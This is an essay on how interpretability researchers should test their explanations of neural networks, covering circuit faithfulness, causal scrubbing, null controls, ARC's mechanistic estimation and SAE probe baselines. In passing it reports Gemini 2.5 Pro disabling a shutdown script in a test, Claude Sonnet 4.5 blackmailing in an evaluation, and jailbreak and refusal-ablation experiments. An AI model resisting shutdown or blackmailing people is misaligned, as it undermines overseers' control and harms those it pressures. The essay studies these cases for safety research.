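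A faithfulness value far above 1 is as much a mismatch as one far below it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one kind of ambiguous sentence in a small model, so the circuit's preference was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. This may be because the circuit left out components that oppose the preference. A match on a single input is also weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit that computes something quite different may happen to agree with the model on that input.

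### Testing what a component carries

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what information it carries. An *interchange intervention* tests that more directly. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and picks two inputs that give one of its intermediate variables different values. The researcher then runs the network on one input, but replaces the activation that supposedly holds this variable with the one from the other input. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm gives when the variable is swapped in the same way. This is a form of activation patching in which the proposed algorithm predicts the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of when an understandable algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

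Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the sentence about Mary and John. Some early heads detect that John occurs twice, and later heads use this to shift attention away from John. The early heads could be passing on the name or its position in the sentence. When the researchers patched in the early heads' output from sentences with an altered position signal, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads directly. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. So these heads mainly pass on the position, which ablation would not have revealed.

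A failed interchange intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes, researchers have to guess which variables correspond to which parts of the network, and if they guess wrong, they can miss structure that is there.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends the idea to a whole explanation at once. In one example, a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so A's activation on one should work equally well in a run on the other. If component C is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing starts at the output, works backwards through the network, and makes random swaps of both kinds wherever the hypothesis allows them.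 If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not hurt the network's performance.

Replacing a component's activation with one from another input has an advantage over setting it to zero or to an average. The replacement is a value the component really produces, so the swap removes the connection with the current input without feeding the network unnatural values.

Redwood Research tested an account of how a small network checks whether brackets balance. They scored it on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. A broad claim about three attention heads, with the details filled in for only some of them, kept 84% to 88% of the performance. With all the details filled in, it kept 72%. The researchers also tested the usual simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model, which kept only 35%. Revising that account to let information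 flow along several extra paths raised the score to 86%.

A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, swaps that preserve one also preserve the other, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two readings of the neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example. An explanation that leaves out heads that suppress the behaviour can also score too well, for the same reason that faithfulness can exceed 1.

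Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that few people had adopted it, partly because it is annoying to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which in his opinion they are. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and thinks people who work with model internals should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. He may be right about where to spend effort, but if explanations keep failing a strict test, the natural response in a descriptive paper is to make weaker claims.

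### How strictly OpenAI tested its sparse circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network easier to explain instead of improving the analysis. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

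For each task, an automatic procedure deleted neurons and other small units until it found the smallest circuit that still met a fixed standard of performance. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those it found in ordinary models of comparable ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the string ends.

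Gao and colleagues' test was stricter than Wang and colleagues' 2022 test in several ways. Wang and colleagues worked with whole attention heads and left the MLP layers alone, although GPT-2 small can't do the task without them. As Gao notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, each of those heads contains 64 channels, while the sparse circuits use only a handful of channels and neurons. Wang and colleagues also took their averages over sentences built from the same templates with other names, so an ablated head could still supply the grammatical context. Gao and colleagues averaged over all the model's training data, which removes that context too. They also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed.

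Still, the authors say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing would let an irrelevant unit take any value it normally takes, but they only froze such units at their average. In early experiments, the stricter test was much harder to pass. They argue that the difference isn't too serious, since unnatural activations should hurt a circuit more often than they help it. This is plausible, but the procedure selected each circuit with the other units frozen at their averages. It also rescaled the circuit's final outputs, a step whose justification the authors call unclear. Some of the measured performance may depend on the freezing and rescaling.

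The results also describe unusual networks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever compete with frontier models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a short explanation can account for the effect of ablating a single weight. Such explanations succeed for about 15% of the non-zero weights in the sparse OpenAI model and 0.4% of those in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. A rigorous explanation of a sparse model is therefore a real descriptive result, but researchers need separate evidence that ordinary models work the same way.

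### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to connect the strength of a claim to the evidence for it. The ladder has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests except when a "jailbreak" prompt gets it to comply.

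| Rung | Question about refusal | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | People can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
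| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A probe gives evidence of association, while ablation and patching are interventions. Counterfactual claims are more contentious. Doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, but they must still decide what else to hold fixed. If someone ablates a Name Mover Head and a backup head takes over, whether the original head was necessary depends on whether the backup is allowed to respond. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state such conditions explicitly, but leave open when ordinary patching is enough.

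A sufficient cause need not be a necessary one. If a hallway light has a switch at each end, flipping one changes the light, but so does flipping the other. Similarly, changing a set of components may be enough to produce refusal even though other components could produce it too. Testing in both directions helps, because removing the components may reveal the other route. It still doesn't prove that the circuit is unique, since a different circuit might pass both tests.

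Researchers need *identification*, which means showing that the evidence excludes rival explanations as well as fitting the preferred one. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Repeatedly looking at them and weighing them won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, repeating an ablation on more prompts of the same kind can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results on those prompts.

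Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification." Activation patching, for instance, supports a claim about the mechanism only if the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate routes that are normally inactive, and the metric measures the right behaviour. They cite work by Makelov and colleagues, who patched the apparent direction of a known feature and changed the behaviour as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the original result hadn't shown that the feature's direction was responsible.

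Lin and Liu looked at ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from identification. The sample is small, and they chose it by hand. They also criticize Wang and colleagues for never stating the assumption that their circuit covers all the causal routes. This seems harsh, since Wang and colleagues tested that assumption and reported that it failed, which is more useful than stating it.

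### What random networks show

Null controls guard against the simpler mistake of finding structure that the analysis would have found anywhere. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used networks with random weights as a control for saliency maps, which Marks gives as an example of an illusion. Some kinds of map failed the test because they looked much the same for those networks as for trained ones.

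Heap and colleagues did the equivalent for SAEs in 2025. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. One kept the overall scale of the trained weights, another also kept the trained representations of individual tokens, and a third was the model as it was before training. They trained SAEs on the trained and random models and asked a language model to explain 100 latents from each SAE. The language model then saw texts with certain words marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks showed where the latent was active. The scores for random networks were closest to those for trained networks in the larger models. In a further control, where each occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise, the language model did about as well as guessing.

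Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. The SAEs had therefore picked up an effect of training that the usual score didn't detect. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Researchers can thus use a null control to find better measures as well as to identify bad ones.

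The fair control for a circuit is a random circuit inside the same trained network, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used, rather than a circuit in a network with random weights. A network with random weights can't do the task, so there is no behaviour for its circuits to reproduce. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies formal statistical tests to published circuits and reports that, in two of them, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model. A circuit can easily outperform random circuits and still contain many edges that don't matter.

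A 2025 paper that compared interpretability with scanning a dead salmon extended the warning about false positives to the whole field. In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues concluded that a behaviour can have more than one explanation that meets the field's own criteria. Beating a null control doesn't show that an explanation is the only one, because two incompatible explanations can both do far better than chance.

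### When the circuit depends on the analyst

In his August 2026 study, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale measured how much this could matter in practice. He imagined two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software and must file an explanation under the European Union's AI Act. He used GPT-2 small on the task from Wang and colleagues and varied seven choices: the algorithm that finds the circuit, the ablation method, the altered prompts used for comparison, the metric, the rule that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. He registered the plan before running the main analysis.

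He ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which part of the network was mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread. For two combinations picked at random, the statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their combined edges.

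The 73% figure exaggerates the disagreement about mechanism, because the statements partly describe the circuit's size, which depends largely on the analysts' choices. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which part of the network was responsible. For random circuits of equal size, the figure was 38%. The discovered circuits therefore do carry information, but an explanation that differs between analysts in more than a quarter of pairs is a poor basis for a legal filing.

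Another reason for caution about the headline number is that a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right, hardly better than guessing between two names. A careful researcher would have discarded most of these. Small circuits probably don't explain all the disagreement, since more than half of pairs disagreed even among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges. But the study would be more persuasive if it had first required every circuit to do the task well.

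Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret such disagreements more optimistically. They varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. If that were generally true, two analysts who found different circuits might be describing the same mechanism in terms of different parts. Mahale tested this by checking whether his circuits succeeded on the same examples. They agreed about as often as expected by chance given their overall accuracy (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not interchangeable. The two studies varied the analysis in different ways, so both results may be right.

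Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, and he had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. It tests automatically discovered circuits and rough statements about layers, so it doesn't overturn detailed findings such as the copying behaviour of the Name Mover Heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests, but doesn't show, that although many circuits may be equally faithful, one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. This is another reason to test circuits in both directions.

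### What a descriptive paper owes

A paper that only describes a network should include an intervention, a null control, and a check on at least one rival explanation, but it doesn't need a task baseline. None of the sources sets out exactly this list. Heap and colleagues ask for the null control, and Joshi and colleagues and Lin and Liu ask for most of the rest. The combination seems to be the minimum that would have caught the errors above.

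The evidence needed depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is only that people can read some information from a layer, a probe and a null control are enough, without an intervention. Claiming that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour requires ablating everything else and comparing the result with random circuits of the same size. Claiming that it is *the* circuit also requires removing it, looking for backups, and checking whether other reasonable choices of method lead to the same answer. Few researchers could test thousands of combinations of methods, but repeating the analysis with another ablation method and another metric takes little work, and they should weaken a claim that doesn't survive even that. Joshi and colleagues found in a pilot study that roughly half of the claims they examined could be read as stronger than their evidence, so many papers could meet the standard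 just by changing their wording.

A paper that fails one of these tests can still be good science, as the 2022 circuit paper was, if it reports the failure and limits its claims accordingly. Checking rival explanations takes the most thought, because the researcher has to think of a plausible alternative and then find an input or intervention for which the two explanations predict different results.

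## Prediction as a test of understanding

Google DeepMind has good reason to ask descriptive work for correct predictions. Researchers usually write an explanation after looking at some data, and they can adjust it until it fits. Someone who reads 20 texts on which a latent is active might describe it as "instructions in recipes" because that fits all 20, but "instructions" or "mentions of food" might fit just as well. The researcher can't adjust the description to fit texts nobody has looked at yet, so correct predictions about those texts are stronger evidence.

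New cases help only if rival explanations predict different results for them. Suppose a reader considers an explanation and its only rival equally likely, and an experiment then changes the model's behaviour. If the change had a 90% chance under the explanation and an 80% chance under the rival, the reader's confidence in the explanation should rise from 50% to only 53%. If it had a 10% chance under the rival, that confidence should rise to 90%.

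A prediction counts as non-trivial here if the researcher states it before seeing the result, a serious rival explanation disagrees with it, and a naive rule would get it wrong. The naive rule matters more than people tend to expect. In an invented example, a researcher ablates 20 components one at a time and uses an explanation to predict whether the model's answer will change. The predictions are right 18 times. But most of the ablations do nothing, so someone who always says "nothing changes" is right 16 times. A skill score takes this into account:

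$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{naive accuracy}}{1 - \text{naive accuracy}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.5.$$

A score of 0 means that the explanation does no better than the naive rule, and 1 means that it makes no mistakes. Here the explanation reduces the mistakes from four to two. The formula has the same form as the one for faithfulness.

The explanation is only two cases ahead of the naive rule, so 20 cases are too few for much confidence. The researcher would learn more from interventions that often change the answer. If 10 of the 20 ablations changed the answer, the naive rule would be right half the time, and 18 correct predictions would give a skill score of 0.8.

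### Predictions that researchers have tested

Automated scoring tests only whether a written description of a latent predicts which new texts will activate it. Joshi and colleagues classify a good score as evidence of association. It shows that the description distinguishes texts that activate the latent from texts that don't, but the latent may have no effect on the output. The naive rule that a latent will be active on the same words as before can also predict well. For example, when a latent responds to a single token, as many did in Heap and colleagues' random networks, a description that just names the token will predict it well. It would therefore make sense to compare each description with the naive rule.

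Adding more texts of the same kind doesn't rule out every rival explanation, as the translation example from Lee and colleagues showed. If every cheerful text in a sample is about films, "cheerful" and "about films" will score equally well however large the sample is.

Google DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance tested a riskier prediction, about the effect of editing a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. The prompt warned that the computer would shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Models sometimes resisted even when the prompt explicitly asked them to allow the shutdown.

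One explanation was that the model was trying to preserve itself. After reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, the researchers proposed instead that it was confused about which instruction to follow, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. If so, the resistance should stop once the prompt made clear which instruction had priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

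A rule that predicts no change would have missed this result, and a strong drive for self-preservation should have persisted after the edit. But a weak drive that gives way to a firm instruction would produce the same result, so the experiment is better evidence against a strong drive than it is for confusion. A further test could remove the maths problems. If the model still disabled the script when it had nothing left to finish, that would be evidence against the confusion account.

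Researchers can also predict how a system will perform before they build it, as they did with the hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The hybrid did considerably better than the base model alone. If training had taught the reasoning model new skills, and not just when to backtrack, the hybrid should have performed about as badly as the base model. A skill score is again the natural measure, with the base model's performance as 0 and the reasoning model's as 1. The gap between the hybrid's score and 1 is the part of the improvement from reasoning training that learning when to backtrack doesn't explain.

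### Can an explanation match random sampling?

A much stricter test is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights and structure, without running it on examples. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks. ARC equates explaining one of these networks with producing such an estimate, which it calls a *mechanistic estimate*.

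The rival method is random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and counts the correct answers. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is roughly the conjecture that for any computational budget, some mechanistic procedure, given suitable hints about the network, has a mean squared error at least as low as that of sampling. This is a baseline for understanding itself, because it compares what people can learn by analysing a network with what they can learn, for the same amount of computation, by watching it. It is also a demanding one. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random inputs give an estimate with a typical error of

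$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{1000}} \approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation that implies only that the network should usually be right is far less precise than that.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but it gives a rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. One of its examples concerns the share of numbers below $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start from the presumption that the numbers split evenly and independently. It would count the 20 cases above the expected 500 but leave the estimate for the unchecked numbers at half, so the total would barely move from 50%. The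 reason for the rule is that a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input that people sample.

ARC's smallest worked example has 10 parameters. The network receives two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and should indicate the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two outputs. ARC proved that this difference always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that vary between six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs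 to estimate the rate as accurately.

Checking every region in turn stops working for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters and three inputs, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling.

They failed with a network of 432 parameters that receives ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They did find out what some of its 16 neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number up to a certain point, and others track the largest number when one is left out. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one, and they hadn't dealt with the errors in their approximations. They therefore had no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy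 and don't consider it explained.

The descriptions of individual neurons may well be correct, and many papers would present them as the finding. The handmade network shows that the algorithm works, but not that the trained network uses it. ARC's test makes this difference hard to overlook, because the parts nobody has understood also affect the accuracy. A lucky guess won't pass either, because ARC averages a method's error over many noisy versions of the network.

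An explanation that passes a prediction test might still be impossible for a person to understand. The stated goal of the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is an algorithm that can use the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. This is a reasonable goal for checking safety, but most descriptive papers claim to offer explanations that people can follow.

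### What happened after AlgZoo

ARC's next successes were with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate statistics of the activations, such as means and covariances, layer by layer up to the output. For networks of width $n$ and a typical error of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. They proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the depth is fixed, the required error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. Hilton, Robinson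 and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, developed similar methods for random mathematical problems, which also involve no learning.

Most interpretability research uses networks with random weights as null controls. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) instead treats them as the base case of something like a proof by induction. The next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, is the hard part, because training can make complicated statistical relationships important, and the current method doesn't track them.

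Depth makes prediction difficult even in untrained networks. In June, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened a contest to estimate the outputs of random networks by any method, and predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published entries, improved forms of sampling did best, ahead of methods that relied only on formulas. jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running* (2026), reports that formulas stop beating sampling at about 24 layers when the network is 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers when it is 1,024 wide.

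A good score in such a contest doesn't by itself show understanding. Some of the best entries replaced random inputs with very evenly spread ones, which beats random sampling but still only involves observing what the network does. ARC had hoped to formally recognise mechanistic methods, based on a conjecture that some mechanistic estimate always does strictly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. They say that it doesn't affect the weaker matching principle. They also note that methods with evenly spread inputs often beat random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. Readers therefore have to check how researchers arrived at an estimate as well as how accurate it is.

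None of this is close to working on large models. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of maths problem by running the model, but can't predict the rate from how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Almost no descriptive papers would pass if they had to match sampling, so the test is more useful for measuring how much remains unexplained than as a requirement for publication.

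### Choosing the test after the insight

Google DeepMind allows researchers to choose a test after they have had their insight, as happened with the hybrid model. This is sensible for exploratory work, since nobody can design a test for an idea they haven't had yet, and it does no harm if the researchers don't know how the test will turn out. But they can choose an easy test, or try several and report the best. If a worthless explanation has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The team rightly says that failing to find any test after genuine effort is a bad sign, but finding one is weaker evidence the more tests researchers try.

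Google DeepMind's team is more careful when it discusses Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several steering vectors stopped the model from saying that it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. The team argues that researchers should adjust the steering until it actually suppresses awareness of the test, and should never adjust it to produce more misbehaviour. If the researchers had kept the vector that produced the most blackmail, their selection would have caused part of the increase.

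Testing on hidden cases offers further protection. ARC's contest graded each entry on 100 networks, 50 of them hidden. According to jamesrahenry, some entrants used hundreds of submissions on the 50 public networks, which were unusually easy. The organisers removed two entries whose public scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain.

A simpler approach is feasible for most papers. Before running a test, the researchers can write down what their explanation and its best rival each predict, and afterwards report every test they tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly calls for tests against explicit alternative hypotheses. A colleague who hasn't seen the explanation could also choose the test cases.

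### When an outsider predicts equally well

Google DeepMind's researchers investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown without looking inside the model. They read what it wrote, hypothesized that it was confused, and edited the prompt. If another team had found a circuit for that confusion and used it to predict the effect of the same edit, a correct prediction would have been very little evidence about the circuit, because a careful reader of Gemini's output could have predicted the same thing.

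The naive rule is therefore not always the right baseline. Suppose that in the invented example a second person, who sees only the model's prompts and outputs, correctly predicts 17 of the 20 results. Against that accuracy of 0.85, the explanation's skill score falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the second person gets 18 right, it falls to 0. Outside prediction of this kind is the subject of Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* (2026), in which entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. The organisers scored the programs on unreleased responses.

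So the standard for descriptions also requires comparison with a rival method, which the two-standard view reserves for tool claims, but the comparison has a different purpose. A tool that loses to a simpler method has failed to do what its developers claimed. If predictions based on a description are only as good as an outsider's, the description may still be entirely true, but the researchers have chosen a test that can't show it.

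Researchers can test their understanding better by predicting the effects of changes inside the network. Wang and colleagues used patching to determine whether certain heads in GPT-2 small passed on a name or its position, because normal outputs couldn't settle the question. In an example from Google DeepMind, if a single direction is responsible for refusal, ablating it should make a model comply with harmful requests. Anyone can observe the result without knowing what a direction is. But an outsider who heard that researchers were removing "the refusal direction" would guess the same result, so a more informative prediction would specify which requests the model will still refuse.

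Researchers can also test whether an internal account improves on the outsider's prediction. In the second phase of ARC's contest, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combined a formula based on the weights (75% of the estimate) with a form of sampling designed to reduce random error (25%). The combination did better than either part alone because the two parts had different errors. A descriptive paper could similarly compare how well an outsider predicts the model's behaviour before and after reading the explanation.

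## Comparing a method with simpler ways of doing the task

Suppose a team makes a model more honest by changing its activations, then finds that telling the model to be honest works equally well. Nobody needs the team's method for that purpose, even if the team has described the activations accurately.

The honesty example comes from Marks. In his version, the team has access to the model's internals and some data related to honesty. The competing methods are to instruct the model to be honest, to put some of the honesty data into the prompt as examples (few-shot prompting), and to fine-tune the model on the data. None of these methods requires any understanding of the network.

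### How to build the comparison

The task's goal must not mention interpretability, since that would rule out every method that doesn't use it. The task also needs a measure, such as how often the model gives a false answer to questions it can answer correctly. The measure must also cover side effects, because a model that refused every question would give no false answers. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to use standard benchmarks to check that an intervention doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

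All the methods should then get the same data, access and effort. How strictly this applies to the rival methods depends on what the researchers want to show, and Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration. In a *fair fight*, the rivals work under the same restrictions as the interpretability method, even if the restrictions are artificial. In a *no holds barred* contest, any approach that achieves the goal is allowed, including collecting data that the original set-up ruled out. A demonstration *in the wild* solves a problem that somebody really has. Marks says his own method for making a classifier ignore gender would lose a no-holds-barred contest, because researchers could simply generate data that separates gender from profession.

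Marks asks only that methods be compared under the same restrictions, since he mainly wants evidence that an insight is real. Someone deciding whether to use a tool also needs to know whether those restrictions apply in practice. If a method outperforms simpler ones only when no one is allowed to collect more data, the paper should say so and give some reason to think that users will face the same restriction.

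Equal effort is probably the hardest condition to meet, because researchers know their own method best and want it to work. Marks wants the method to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its developers know about. The baselines need tuning as well. If researchers try ten versions of their method and report the best score, luck will inflate it. If the ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error of 1 percentage point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high. Researchers can avoid this by choosing between versions on one set of examples and reporting the score on another, for both the new method and the baselines.

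The result to report is the difference between the methods, with its uncertainty. Suppose researchers test two methods on $n$ datasets. They should subtract one score from the other on each dataset, because datasets vary a lot in difficulty and this removes most of that variation. If the average difference is $\bar{d}$ and the differences have standard deviation $s_d$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

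$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the new method's average advantage across 100 datasets is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 1.0 points. That result could support a claim that the two methods are about equally good, but not that the new one is better.

The choice of baselines matters even more than the statistics. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", in which a method gets credit for being the best of a weak group of interpretability methods. They ask, for example, whether steering with an SAE improves a model's refusals more than a well-written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. They partly blame incentives. Reviewers accept papers for novel methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. Researchers who add a strong baseline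 therefore risk undermining their main result and gain little if their method wins.

### Detection: sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of this kind, testing whether SAEs help people build better probes. An improvement was plausible because, if latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

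They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each text, they recorded the activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. As baselines, they trained five standard types of classifier on these activations, trying ten settings for each. To build an SAE probe, they converted the activation into latents, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on them.

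Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Besides comparing averages, they imagined a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods and picks the one that does best on validation data, and they tested whether adding SAE probes to the quiver improves the result on test data. This is a sensible test because a method that is worse on average can still be worth having for the cases where it is better.

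With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. An extra option can lower test performance if it scores best on the validation data partly by luck. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half the labels. Validation data would be a poor guide for choosing a probe when labels were flipped, so there they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average under any of these conditions.

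The researchers repeated the comparison on eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, and logistic regression did better again. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. A language model had described this latent as active on mentions of living rooms, but it was mostly active on the English words.

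The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the probes used only the last token. But the baselines still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that learns how to weight the tokens, and let both the SAE probes and the baselines choose between one token and many, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. This happened to them repeatedly. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

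One result did favour SAEs. In the dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using a single SAE latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did, presumably because having only one input made it less able to learn the wrong labels. But logistic regression had been enough to reveal that many labels were wrong, and the two classifiers were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

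Google DeepMind's negative result concerned one task that the company cares about, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. Smith and colleagues trained probes for this task on a mix of harmful requests and harmless instructions. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 examples from other sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless rewrites.

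An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The gap arose partly because the SAEs had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar set than one trained on the activations themselves.

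The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because inspecting their latents led Smith and colleagues to a fix that also helped the linear probe. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless data contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and similar ones. They acknowledge the unfairness, and add that they could plausibly have found the clues without an SAE, given more time.

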